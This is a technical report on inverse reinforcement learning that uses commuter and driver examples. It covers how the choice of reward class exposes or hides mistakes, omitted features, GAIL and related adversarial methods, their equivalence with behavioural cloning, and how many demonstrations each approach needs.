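Suppose a Boltzmann-rational commuter with β = 1 and no discounting walks to work. On some mornings he passes a coin, and he picks it up 73% of the time, so its reward is ln(73/27), or about 1.0. On other mornings he chooses between two streets that are identical except for a delay on one. He avoids the delay 99% of the time, so its reward is −ln 99, or about −4.6. He also passes a turning where he can either turn, which leads to a coin and then the same delay, or walk straight on and meet neither. He takes the turning 90% of the time.

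A reward built from the coin and the delay gives the turning a value of 1.0 − 4.6 = −3.6, so it predicts that he takes the turning 2.7% of the time. The observer can tell from the difference between 2.7% and 90% that something is wrong.

An unrestricted reward can also assign a value to the act of taking the turning. Odds of 9 to 1 require a total value of 2.2, and the other terms add up to −3.6, so the fitting procedure sets the value of the act to 5.8 and every prediction matches. The fitted reward then describes a man who strongly likes taking this turning for its own sake. If he actually takes it because he sees the coin and forgets about the delay, a navigation program that uses the fitted reward will send him into the delay every morning.

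The 5.8 could also be genuine, because the turning might go past a friend's house. With the small reward class, the observer can tell that there is something to explain, but not which explanation is right.

Even this warning depends on how the observer fits the weights. The prediction of 2.7% came from estimating them on the first two choices and testing them on the third. Fitting both weights to all three choices at once, with equally many observations of each, gives a compromise:

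| Choice | Observed | Two weights, fitted to the first two choices | Two weights, fitted to all three | Unrestricted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up the coin | 73% | 73% | 91% | 73% |
| Avoids the delay | 99% | 99% | 81% | 99% |
| Takes the turning | 90% | 2.7% | 72% | 90% |

In the joint fit, the coin is worth 2.4 and the delay penalty is only 1.4. Their order has reversed, so turning is also optimal under this reward. The joint fit spreads the misfit over three moderate errors, which an observer who looks only at the overall fit could easily attribute to noise. A small reward class helps only if the observer compares predicted and actual frequencies in each situation separately, preferably in situations not used for fitting.

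### What each reward class rules out

Between two weights and complete freedom there are several common choices. For the town with 100 states and four actions, where a policy has 300 free numbers, they compare as follows:

| Reward class | Free numbers | Behaviour in one environment that it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Every function of state and action | 400 | None |
| The same, with one action's reward fixed in each state | 300 | None |
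| Every function of the state | 100 | Favouring one of two actions that lead to the same place |
| Weighted sums of 22 features | 22 | Favouring one of two actions that have the same features and lead to the same place |
| A neural network | As many as the designer wants | Depends on its inputs |

**Linear features.** A linear reward is a weighted sum of features the designer chooses, such as minutes, tolls and turns. It leaves out interactions between features, so it can't describe a driver who minds traffic only when she is late, unless the designer adds "traffic while late" as a feature. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, describe two standard versions. One limits the overall size of the weights. The other requires the weights on a list of costs to be non-negative and sum to one, so the designer must already know which features people dislike.

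Ho and Ermon also point out that a program learning to act from a linear class of rewards has to encode the expert's behaviour as one of those rewards. If none of the rewards explains the behaviour well, the program will generally not act like the expert, even with unlimited data. They consider this failure common unless someone has designed the features very carefully.

**State-only rewards.** If the reward depends on the state alone, as in the early methods, two actions in the same state earn the same immediate reward, so any preference between them must come from where they lead. In the maximum causal entropy model, this means that

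(1/β) ln[π(a|s)/π(b|s)] = γ Σ [P(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,b)] v(s′)

for every state and every pair of actions. Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward fits the policy if and only if some v solves all of these equations. In the town there are 300 independent log-odds to match and only 100 values of v, so most policies have no solution. If two lanes of a roundabout lead to the same road and the driver takes the left one 90% of the time, for example, no state-only reward can fit her.

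This protection depends on how the map divides the town into states. If the commuter's turning is the only way into a street, a state-only reward can assign the 5.8 to that street and fit his behaviour perfectly. Restricting the reward to states exposes his mistake only if other routes lead into the same street, because the 5.8 would then distort the predictions for those routes too.

*Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) gives two practical reasons for using state-only rewards. These rewards are more likely to predict behaviour correctly after the environment's dynamics change, and an observer can fit them to a record of visited states that contains no actions. They fail when people care about the action itself. If the driver hates turning across oncoming traffic, a state-only reward can represent this only by lowering the value of the streets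 she would reach that way. It then wrongly predicts that she will avoid those streets even when she can enter them from the other side.

**One known action.** Economists often use a restriction that Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, traces to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002). The observer assumes that the reward of one action in each state is known, for instance that doing nothing is worth zero. This fixes 100 of the reward's 400 numbers and leaves 300 free, as many as the policy has. Setting the known action's reward to zero in Cao and colleagues' formula gives an equation for v with exactly one solution, whatever the policy. The restriction therefore selects exactly one reward for each behaviour and rules out no behaviour, so a procedure that returns a unique answer may still be unable to detect a mistake. The commuter's 5.8 relied on the same convention, since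 walking straight on counted as zero.

**Neural networks.** Ho and Ermon argue that expressive classes such as neural networks are crucial for explaining complex behaviour without hand-crafted features. With enough units, a network can approximate any function of its inputs, so the choice of inputs matters more than the number of parameters. Suppose a network scores each place by whether it has a coin or a delay. A network of any size must still add the value of a coin to the penalty for a delay, and it still predicts 2.7% for the turning. If the designer adds the commuter's location and direction as inputs, the network can learn the 5.8. Designers often supply such detail, as map positions or camera images, because it improves the fit.

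**Priors and penalties.** The observer can prefer some rewards over others instead of excluding any. One way is to require a perfect fit and then choose the simplest reward that achieves it. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) does this for rewards that may change over time, an even larger class that can also fit any policy that changes over time. One of its algorithms finds the reward with the fewest changes. It works backwards from the end of the record, keeping the same reward for as long as one can explain the behaviour before introducing another. Another method looks for the reward that needs the fewest features. Both produce rewards that are easier to read, but neither can reveal a mistake, because they consider only rewards that fit perfectly.

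Skalse and Abate prove a related limit on such preferences. If two rewards produce the same behaviour but call for different decisions, any rule that picks one of them based on that behaviour will be wrong for a person who has the other. A good rule may still be right more often than a bad one, but it can't be guaranteed right for every possible person.

The alternative is to penalise complexity in the reward, accepting a worse fit in return for a simpler reward. Ho and Ermon add such a penalty because an unrestricted reward easily overfits a finite set of demonstrations. For the commuter, suppose the values of the coin and the delay stay fixed, and the penalty subtracts 1 from the log-likelihood for each unit of extra reward for the turning. If he takes the turning on nine mornings out of ten, the best extra reward is 5.0 after ten mornings and 5.7 after a hundred. A penalty keeps the reward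 from fitting accidents, which don't recur, but the evidence from a systematic mistake accumulates until it outweighs any fixed penalty.

Only a hard restriction on the reward function keeps the mistake detectable however much data arrives, and that restriction has to come from knowledge about the task. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) gives two examples of such knowledge. The observer may know that the reward can't depend on certain features, or that it depends only on the state at the end of an episode, as in chess. Skalse and Abate show that such restrictions can remove some of the ambiguity in an inferred reward, but only if the person's true reward is in the restricted class, which nobody can be sure of for most everyday tasks.

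### When a feature is missing

If the reward class leaves out something the person cares about, the fitting procedure adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. Suppose the driver's true reward is −1 per minute and −1 per pound of toll, but the record contains only minutes. On her roads, each minute saved costs £1.50. A route that takes one minute longer is then worth −1 + 1.5 = +0.5 to her overall, so the fitted weight on minutes is +0.5, as if she enjoyed long journeys. If the city abolishes the tolls, the model will wrongly predict that she stays on the slow roads.

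More generally, if each extra unit of a recorded feature comes with c units of a missing one, the recorded feature's estimated weight is w₁ + cw₂ instead of w₁. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. The fit in the example is perfect as long as the ratio of tolls to minutes stays the same, so the observer sees no sign of the error. A journey with a different ratio, such as one on a fast road without a toll, would reveal it.

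A missing feature that is unrelated to the recorded ones looks more like noise. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Doctors always give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest, but the dataset doesn't include blood pressure. Standard inverse reinforcement learning infers that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the decisions are suboptimal, although every doctor chose correctly. At β = 1, the inferred advantage of B is ln 3, or about 1.1, and a program that maximised this reward would give B to everyone.

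Making the reward more expressive doesn't help here. Even an unrestricted reward is a function of the recorded state, and all of these patients have the same recorded state. Such a reward already fits the 75% and 25% perfectly. The problem comes from the restricted list of states, which the analyst may have inherited from whoever designed the database.

When the same person makes many related choices, a missing feature is easier to detect. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) describes a robot arm that estimates β together with the feature weights. If a person guides the arm around a laptop and the robot's features include distance to the laptop, the estimate of β is high and the probability concentrates on the correct weights. If no combination of the robot's features explains the movement, the estimate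 is low and the probability stays spread over the weights. This lets the robot learn little from the demonstration instead of something false. A clumsy demonstration would also lower the estimate, so a low value is a reason to look for missing features but doesn't prove that there are any.

The opposite error is to include a feature that the person wasn't attending to. In Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), *Asking Smarter Questions*, a person teaches a robot to carry a mug of coffee and attends to the mug's distance from the laptop but not from a bystander. A Boltzmann model with a single β treats this inattention as evidence about what the person wants, so the weight it assigns to distance from the bystander is misleading. Irrelevant objects, such as an apple on the table, also receive weights because of chance correlations.

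Merker and colleagues respond with a different prior for each kind of feature. The robot keeps what it learned about features that the person controlled well, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and pulls the weights of irrelevant ones towards zero. It then asks the person to compare pairs of movements that differ in the neglected features. In simulation, this approach did up to 30.8% better than the standard method when the robot could ask only a few questions, and it also significantly improved the inferred rewards in a study with real users. Its weak point is its reliance on a language model to judge relevance from a description of the task. If the model wrongly labels a feature irrelevant, the prior pushes that feature's weight towards zero and recreates the missing-feature problem.

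Benac and colleagues ask how much information would have to be missing for the experts to have acted almost optimally. Their method first fits an ordinary reward to the recorded data and freezes it. For each patient or journey, it then looks for the smallest adjustment to the reward that makes the remaining actions look optimal, with a penalty on the adjustment's total size. They tested it on navigation tasks, a simulator of cancer treatment and intensive care records. The adjustments grew in proportion to how much information the researchers had removed, and stayed small when the removed features were unimportant.

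Without the penalty, the adjustments could encode each expert's entire sequence of actions and make any behaviour look optimal. The result also depends on trusting the experts. An analyst who trusts the database more than the doctors can interpret the same adjustment as a measure of how often the doctors were wrong.

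## When fitting a reward amounts to imitation

People usually fit a reward so that they can give it to a planning program and let the program act. Ho and Ermon noticed that researchers often judged inverse reinforcement learning by how well the resulting policy acted, although fitting a reward was a slow way to get a policy. They therefore worked out which policy results if the reward class is unrestricted and the demonstrator follows the maximum causal entropy model, and found that it copies the demonstrator as closely as the penalty on the reward allows.

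### From rewards to visits

Ho and Ermon write the problem in terms of costs. In terms of rewards, and with β = 1, the fitting procedure chooses r to maximise

J(πₑ) − max [J(π) + H(π)] − ψ(r)

Here J(π) is the expected discounted total reward of a policy π under r, and πₑ is the demonstrator's policy. H(π) is the causal entropy, the bonus for randomness, and ψ(r) is the penalty on the reward. The maximum over policies is the best score any policy could get under r. The reward is chosen to raise the demonstrator's score relative to that maximum, and the competing policy is chosen to lower that relative score, which makes this a max-min problem.

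The next step replaces policies with occupancy measures, which record how often, with discounting, a policy visits each state-action pair:

ρ(s,a) = π(a|s) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

Suppose every evening starts at the junction and γ is 0.9. The driver who takes the motorway 90% of the time has an occupancy of 0.9 for taking the motorway there and 0.1 for taking the back streets. One step later, her occupancy is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.61 for being on a clear motorway and 0.20 for being in a jam.

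Dividing 0.9 by the junction's total of 1 gives back her policy. This works in general:

π(a|s) = ρ(s,a) / Σ ρ(s,a′)

Each policy has one occupancy measure, and each possible occupancy measure determines its policy except in states the policy never reaches. An occupancy measure is possible if the visits to each state equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted flow into it.

The change of variable makes the problem much easier because the total reward J = Σ ρ(s,a)r(s,a) is linear in ρ and the causal entropy is strictly concave in ρ. Under these conditions, choosing the reward first and the policy second gives the same solution as the reverse order. Inverse reinforcement learning finds the reward in this solution, and planning with that reward finds the policy.

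Ho and Ermon use this to prove their central result, Proposition 3.2. Fitting a reward and then planning with it gives the policy that minimises

d(ρ, ρₑ) − H(π), where d(ρ, ρₑ) = max [Σ (ρₑ − ρ) r − ψ(r)]

ρₑ is the demonstrator's occupancy measure, and the maximum now runs over all rewards. The distance d is the largest lead that any reward can give the demonstrator over the policy, after subtracting the penalty on that reward. If some cheap reward separates the two clearly, the distance is large. The fitted reward has dropped out of the problem, and what remains is an instruction to visit the same places and do the same things there as the demonstrator.

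### Rewards as prices

Corollary 3.2.1 covers the case with no penalty on the reward. Suppose the driver takes the motorway 90% of the time and the learner 80%. A reward of k for taking the motorway gives the driver a lead of 0.1k, and without a penalty, k has no upper limit. Any mismatch therefore makes the distance between them infinite, so the learned policy must match the driver's occupancy measure exactly.

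The matching problem is to find the most random policy that visits every state-action pair as often as the demonstrator does. This gives one constraint for each state-action pair. As in the earlier derivations, each constraint has a multiplier, and here that multiplier is the fitted reward for the pair. Optimisation theory calls the problem of finding the multipliers the dual of the original problem, so inverse reinforcement learning is the dual of matching visits.

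A fitting procedure can find these rewards by trial and error. Considering only the choice at the junction, it starts with equal rewards, so the learner takes the motorway half the time. The driver takes it 90% of the time, so the procedure raises the motorway's reward by the shortfall of 0.4 and lowers that of the back streets by the same amount. The gap between the rewards is now 0.8, and the learner takes the motorway 69% of the time. Another step widens the gap to 1.22 and raises this to 77%. The adjustments stop at a gap of 2.20, where the learner also takes the motorway 90% of the time.

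A fitted reward can reproduce someone's behaviour without revealing its cause. A reward gap of 2.20 makes an otherwise indifferent chooser behave like the driver, whether the driver is saving time, following a habit or misjudging the traffic. The fitted rewards aren't unique either, since Cao and colleagues' formula gives a different set for every choice of v(s).

An exact match is also a poor goal when the record is finite. Most state-action pairs in a large environment never appear in the record, so the learner would have to avoid them just because nobody happened to try them. An exact match can even be impossible. If the driver met a jam on 30 of her 90 motorway evenings, although the true chance is one in four, no policy has the recorded occupancy measure, because her choices don't affect the jams.

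### How the penalty shapes the copy

A penalty on the reward relaxes the match, and its form determines which differences matter. One extreme penalty allows only rewards that are weighted sums of chosen features, with a weight vector of length at most 1. The distance is then the length of the difference between the demonstrator's and the learner's average feature totals. If the driver averages 12 minutes on motorways and 3 turns, and the learner averages 9 minutes and 7 turns, the differences are 3 and −4, so the distance is 5. The reward that achieves this distance gives motorway minutes a weight of 0.6 and turns a weight of −0.8.

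Matching feature totals is weaker than imitation. Over one choice of each kind, the commuter from the previous section averages 1.63 coins and 0.91 delays. A model with two weights fitted to all three choices reproduces both totals but gets all three frequencies wrong. For example, it predicts that he takes the turning 72% of the time, when he actually takes it 90% of the time. With a small reward class, a fitted model can therefore behave differently from the person it was fitted to, for better or worse.

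Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, worked out the distances for several other penalties. Together with those of Ho and Ermon, they are:

| Restriction or penalty on the reward | Distance that the policy minimises |
|---|---|
| None | Zero for an exact match, infinite otherwise |
| Weighted sums of features, with weights of length at most 1 | Length of the difference in feature totals |
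| Rewards between −R and R | Total variation: half the sum of the absolute differences in visits, times 2R |
| Similar state-action pairs must have similar rewards | Wasserstein-1: how far visits would have to move to turn one occupancy measure into the other, times a constant |
| αr², averaged over the demonstrator's visits | χ²: squared differences relative to the demonstrator's visits, divided by 4α |
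| GAIL's penalty | Jensen–Shannon divergence: how far each occupancy measure is from the average of the two |

Every distance in the table except the feature-based one is zero only when the occupancy measures are identical. Bounding, smoothing or shrinking an otherwise unrestricted reward therefore changes how the learner trades off its errors, but the goal is still to match the demonstrator's occupancy measure exactly.

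### How GAIL works

Generative adversarial imitation learning comes from a penalty that turns the search for a reward into a classification problem. Ho and Ermon allow only positive rewards and average the following penalty over the demonstrator's visits:

r − ln(1 − exp(−r))

Putting this into the formula for the distance leaves, for each state-action pair, ρₑ ln(1 − exp(−r)) − ρr. Now define D = 1 − exp(−r), which lies between 0 and 1. The expression becomes

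ρₑ ln D + ρ ln(1 − D)

The objective for fitting the reward is the standard score for a classifier that takes state-action pairs from the demonstrator and the learner and assigns each a probability D of having come from the demonstrator. Finding the reward that best separates the two is therefore the same as training the best classifier, and the reward is r = −ln(1 − D).

The algorithm repeats three steps:

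1. Run the current policy in the environment or a simulator, and record the state-action pairs it visits.
2. Adjust the classifier to give higher probabilities to the demonstrator's pairs and lower ones to the policy's.
3. Improve the policy slightly by reinforcement learning, using −ln(1 − D) as the reward and, if desired, adding a bonus for randomness.

Ho and Ermon carry out the third step with trust region policy optimisation, which limits how much the policy can change in each update. The limit matters because the reward estimates are noisy. Their overall design follows generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one neural network produces images and a second learns to tell them from real ones.

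Suppose the learner starts by taking each route 50% of the time at the junction. The best classifier gives the motorway a D of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64 and the back streets a D of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17. The rewards are 1.03 and 0.18, so the learner starts taking the motorway more often. Once it takes the motorway 90% of the time, as the driver does, D is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69 for both routes. The learner then has no incentive to change, and the final reward doesn't show which route the driver preferred.

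Anyone reusing GAIL code should check how it defines D. Ho and Ermon defined it as the probability that a pair came from the learner. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that most modern implementations use the opposite convention, as this report does. Confusing the two conventions rewards the learner for behaving unlike the demonstrator.

GAIL needs a lot of interaction with the environment, while behavioural cloning needs none. Ho and Ermon found that GAIL needed about as much as training the expert on the true reward, and suggested starting from a cloned policy to save time. This interaction lets the learner practise in the states its own actions lead to. A cloned policy is trained only on the demonstrator's states, so a small error can take it to unfamiliar states, where it makes larger errors.

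Imitation is sometimes what people want. Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained simulated drivers on recordings of real highway traffic so that developers could test self-driving cars in realistic traffic. Simulated drivers that never made human mistakes would make such a test too easy. The researchers had to extend GAIL to let several simulated drivers learn together, add knowledge about driving to the reward, and separate individual driving styles.

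### Keeping a reward in the adversarial method

GAIL's reward goes flat because its classifier has to account for the learner as well as the demonstrator. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, avoid this by putting the learner's known probabilities into the classifier. For a trajectory ξ with total reward r(ξ), their classifier is

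D(ξ) = p(ξ) / [p(ξ) + q(ξ)], where p(ξ) = exp(r(ξ))/Z

q(ξ) is the probability that the learner produces the trajectory, and Z makes the values of p add up to one. Only r and Z remain to be learned, and the classifier is best when p equals the demonstrator's distribution, whatever the learner is doing. Finn and colleagues prove that training this GAN is equivalent to an existing sampling method for maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

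Adversarial training can have an advantage over fitting the policy directly. Suppose half of all drivers pass a stalled car on the left and half on the right, and the policy can represent steering only as a single bell curve. Maximum likelihood centres the curve between the two groups, on the stalled car. An adversarially trained policy tends to settle on one side, which loses variety but avoids a crash. This advantage depends on the reward being more flexible than the policy.

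Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the classifier to single actions, because whole trajectories gave estimates too noisy to learn from. Their method, AIRL, uses

D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / [exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s)]

where π is the learner's policy. When training finishes, f equals the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy. The method has kept a reward, but it is the log-policy reward from the previous section, which pays the learner for copying the demonstrator.

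Fu and colleagues recognised this and proposed a restricted version, f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), in which g depends only on the state and h captures the value of future states. If the true reward depends only on the state, transitions are deterministic, and the states meet a further condition on how they connect, g recovers that reward up to a constant. AIRL did about as well as GAIL in ordinary imitation and much better when the environment changed, but that advantage depends on the restriction.

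IQ-Learn removes the contest between reward and policy by learning only a soft Q-function. With β = 1, Q already determines the policy, and rearranging the soft Bellman equation gives the reward:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

The method then maximises the demonstrator's average reward, minus a penalty and the value of the starting state. This objective has a single peak, so training is more stable than GAIL's. Without the penalty, the V terms from successive states cancel along the demonstrator's trajectories and leave the average of Q(s,a) − V(s). This is the average log-probability of her actions, which behavioural cloning also maximises, so the two objectives differ only in the penalty.

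Garg and colleagues report that IQ-Learn's rewards correlate strongly with the true ones on standard benchmarks. This is encouraging for cases where the demonstrator is competent and the environment doesn't change, but it doesn't test whether the method can separate a demonstrator's preferences from systematic mistakes. A reviewer in the Alignment Newsletter welcomed the more stable training but found the performance comparisons somewhat misleading, because two rival methods had scored better in their original papers.

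Much recent work applies adversarial imitation to generative models, treating a whole response as a single action. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) adds GAIL's reward to a task reward for a program that plays chords with a live musician, so a program that earns a high task score with unrealistic music gets a lower reward from GAIL. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) trains a classifier on human answers, but counts its score only when a language model's response passes an automatic check. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) describes RARO, a related method that learns only from demonstrations and uses one model to both write and judge responses.

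*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) moves back towards feature matching. Its classifier takes only features chosen by the practitioner as input, and the practitioner can use its score either to select the best of several responses or to train the model.

GAIL is still unstable. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) points out that its reward grows sharply as D, the classifier's output, approaches 1. If an overconfident classifier raises D from 0.9 to 0.999, the reward rises from 2.3 to 6.9, even if the action was poor. The survey describes clipping these outliers as a remedy.

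### The equivalence with behavioural cloning

Ho and Ermon's corollary concerns a demonstrator whose occupancy measure we know exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove an equivalence that also holds for any finite set of demonstrations. They consider tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. Take any class of policies that someone might use for behavioural cloning, such as all the policies that a particular neural network can represent, provided that their log-probabilities are bounded. For each policy p in the class, define the reward

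r(s,a) = (1/β) ln p(a|s)

The second part of their Theorem 3.1 states that max-min inverse reinforcement learning over these rewards is the same problem as behavioural cloning over the original policies.

The proof is short. As in the previous section, such a reward makes every soft value zero, so the best score that any policy can get is also zero. The loss for a recorded journey is this best score minus the reward that the demonstrator collected, or

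0 − (1/β) Σ ln p(a|s)

Behavioural cloning minimises −Σ ln p(a|s), so its loss differs from the reward-fitting loss only by the factor 1/β. The driver took the motorway on nine of the ten evenings. At β = 1, a policy that takes the motorway 90% of the time has a loss of 3.25 under both methods, and a policy that takes it 80% of the time has a loss of 3.62. Both methods rank every candidate policy in the same order, so they choose the same one and overfit in the same way.

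Some recent methods use this equivalence deliberately. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates the policy by behavioural cloning and takes its scaled logarithm as a first estimate of the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) adds a step for people who need a reward that meets a particular convention, for example that doing nothing is worth zero. More generally, the analyst picks reference probabilities μ(a|s) and fixes the average reward under them at g(s). The method then solves

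Q(s,a) = ln π(a|s) − g(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) Σ μ(a′|s′) Q(s′,a′)

and sets r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Σ μ(a′|s)Q(s,a′) + g(s). The equation is linear and has one solution. The demonstrator's choices enter only through the cloned policy π, so the analyst can switch to another convention without fitting the behaviour again.

Under the first part of the theorem, max-min fitting with unlimited data is equivalent, for any reward class, to choosing the reward that makes the demonstrator's actions most probable. With finite data, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove the equivalence only when the starting state and all transitions are deterministic. So the match between feature matching and maximum likelihood that Gleave and Toyer describe need not be exact for a finite record of journeys with random outcomes.

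The difference comes from luck. After the slip road, the driver expects a value of −15 on average, so a clear motorway at −10 is good luck worth 5 and a jam at −30 is bad luck worth −15. Suppose she meets four jams on ten motorway evenings, when the expected number is 2.5. Her luck adds up to 6 × 5 − 4 × 15 = −30. Max-min fitting compares her recorded visits with the visits expected under a policy, so the extra jams tend to lower its estimate of how much she minds them. Maximum likelihood uses only the actions she took in each state, and she didn't choose the jams.

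Maximum likelihood has a different drawback, which is that its loss need not be convex when transitions are random. An algorithm that improves the reward step by step may then get stuck at a local optimum. This can't happen with the max-min loss, which is always convex. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a two-step problem in which two rewards have losses of 1.29 and 1.48, while the reward halfway between them has a loss of 1.64. It is an open question whether any algorithm can use the data as efficiently as possible and still run in a reasonable time.

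If computation is not a constraint, their advice for someone who only wants to imitate behaviour depends on whether the reward or the policy is simpler. Inverse reinforcement learning is preferable if a few reward features explain the behaviour but the policy is hard to write down. For instance, a route across a city may follow from a dislike of traffic and turns, but listing the right move at every junction would take thousands of numbers. Behavioural cloning is preferable if a simple policy fits the behaviour and no reward in the chosen class produces it.

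### What a planner can do with the fitted reward

If the program plans with the same noise model that the observer used to fit the reward, a perfectly fitting reward reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour. The program takes the motorway 90% of the time with the driver's reward, and the turning 90% of the time with the commuter's. This is useful for simulating people, but behavioural cloning gives the same policy more directly.

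An assistant would normally drop the noise and take the best action every time. If the noise applies to the optimal Q-values, the person's most frequent action in each state also has the highest fitted Q-value, so the assistant always takes it. For the driver, this removes the one evening in ten when she takes the back streets. If those evenings were slips, she gains an average of 0.22 in reward per evening.

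The commuter takes the turning 90% of the time because he forgets about the delay, and the program takes it every time. Because the turning's true value is −3.6, his average loss grows from 3.2 to 3.6 per morning. In a two-way choice, full optimisation thus corrects mistakes that people make less than half the time, and repeats every time those that they make more often. A cloned policy that always takes its most probable action does the same.

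The maximum causal entropy model complicates this, because it adds a bonus for randomness in future choices. Skalse and Abate analyse its policies separately from those with noise on the optimal Q-values. Suppose a driver can go home by the ring road, worth −11, or through the town centre, which leads to four streets worth −12 each. At β = 1 and without discounting, the town centre has a soft value of −12 + ln 4 = −10.6, so the driver chooses it 60% of the time. A program that drops the bonus takes the ring road, which is better by 1.

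Even this program needs only the cloned policy and a map. Under the log-policy reward, the ring road scores ln 0.40, or about −0.90, and the town centre scores ln 0.60 + ln 0.25, or about −1.90. The difference is 1, the same as under the true reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that if the demonstrator follows the maximum causal entropy model, the difference in value between any two policies is the same under the log-policy reward as under the true one. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves a similar result and stresses that it depends on keeping the same transition probabilities and discount factor.

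**Planning in a changed environment.** Once the transitions change, rewards that fitted the old behaviour equally well can lead to different actions. This is the only case where a fitted reward can give an answer that a copy of the behaviour can't. Suppose roadworks jam the motorway every evening. If the driver's reward is −1 per minute, the motorway's Q falls to −2 + 0.9 × (−30) = −29, against −17.7 for the back streets. At β = 1, the model predicts she takes the motorway about one evening in 80,000. Under the log-policy reward, she still takes it 90% of the time, because that reward is attached to the turn itself.

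Both rewards fit her old choices perfectly, so the observer can't use those choices to pick between them. The better prediction comes from assuming that she cares about minutes, and the observer has to build that assumption into the reward class.

Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, make a much stronger assumption, that each reward in their class is given for reaching one goal state. Their program first practises reaching many goals without demonstrations, then infers the goal behind a single demonstration and heads for it. The inference has to correct for how easy each goal is to reach. If every road home crosses the same roundabout, the driver's nightly visits there are no evidence that she wants to be there. Wantlin and colleagues prove that an earlier method, which matches the demonstrator's visits without this correction,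 systematically misidentifies what the demonstrator is doing. Their own method can represent an aim only if its states can express that aim as a goal, so for a driver who wants a quiet journey home, it would need a state that records how quiet the journey has been.

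## Counting the demonstrations each choice needs

The program by Wantlin and colleagues can work from a single demonstration because it uses a small class of reward functions and already has a model of its environment. A small class leaves fewer numbers to estimate, and a model of the environment lets a program act sensibly in states that no demonstration reached.

Suppose a burst pipe diverts the driver onto a street that isn't in her log. A cloned policy has no data on what she does there. A program with a road map can steer back to a street where her usual turn is recorded, even without information about her preferences. If it also has a measure of how much she minds travel time and tolls, it can plan the rest of the trip as she would. Her preferences alone wouldn't help much, because without a map the program couldn't work out which turn was quicker.

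### From parameters to journeys

The town has 100 states with four actions in each, so an unrestricted reward has 400 numbers. The driver's choices determine only 300 of them, which is also how many free numbers her policy has. Learning an unrestricted reward therefore takes as much data as behavioural cloning, as their equivalence would suggest. A reward built from three features, say minutes, tolls and turns, has only three weights to learn.

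A standard approximation converts these counts into the number of journeys needed. If the candidate policies include her true policy and the record is long, a maximum-likelihood fit of p free parameters to n journeys has an expected Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of about p/(2n) from her behaviour. The KL divergence is how much lower, on average, a journey's log-probability is under the fitted policy than under her true policy. At a divergence of 0.05, her true policy gives a typical journey a probability about 5% higher than the fitted policy does.

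| What the observer fits | Free numbers | Numbers that her choices determine | Journeys for a divergence of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward with three weights | 3 | 3 | 30 |
| Unrestricted reward | 400 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Policy with separate probabilities in each state | 300 | 300 | 3,000 |

The hundredfold saving requires the three features to describe her exactly. It also requires a map, because the program has to work out which policy each set of weights implies. Other short descriptions of behaviour could save as much as a reward does. If three numbers determined her chance of each turn directly, cloning would also need only about 30 journeys.

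### How errors add up over a journey

Cloning is often thought to need more data than such counts suggest, because its errors can compound. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes the standard analysis, which bounds the clone's shortfall in total reward by a constant multiple of RH ln|Π|/n. Here n is the number of demonstrations, H is the number of steps in each, total reward lies between 0 and R, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R equals H, and a task twice as long needs four times as many demonstrations to guarantee the same shortfall.

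Foster and colleagues prove a better limit for a demonstrator who always takes the same action in the same state. If the program minimises −Σ ln p(a|s), the usual loss for cloning, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ

J(πₑ) − J(π) ≤ 8R ln(2|Π|/δ)/n

The length of the journey now matters only through R. The proof bounds the chance that the clone departs from the demonstrator's choices at least once in a journey. Both visit the same states until the first departure, so this chance is the same whichever of them is choosing the actions. A journey with a departure loses at most R, and one without loses nothing. The older analysis bounded the average error per step instead, so it had to multiply by the number of steps.

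The town has 4¹⁰⁰ policies of this kind, and the logarithm of that number is 139. The formula shows that about 11,400 journeys are enough to guarantee a shortfall of at most 10% of R with 95% confidence. If the driver instead follows the best policy for some three-weight reward, and each weight can take 100 values, there are at most a million candidate policies and 1,400 journeys are enough. Both figures are worst-case guarantees, so a real program may need far fewer journeys.

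The result holds only if the candidates include the demonstrator's policy and that policy is the same at every step, or at least shares most of its parameters across steps. With a separate policy for each step, ln|Π| grows in proportion to H and the quadratic dependence on H returns.

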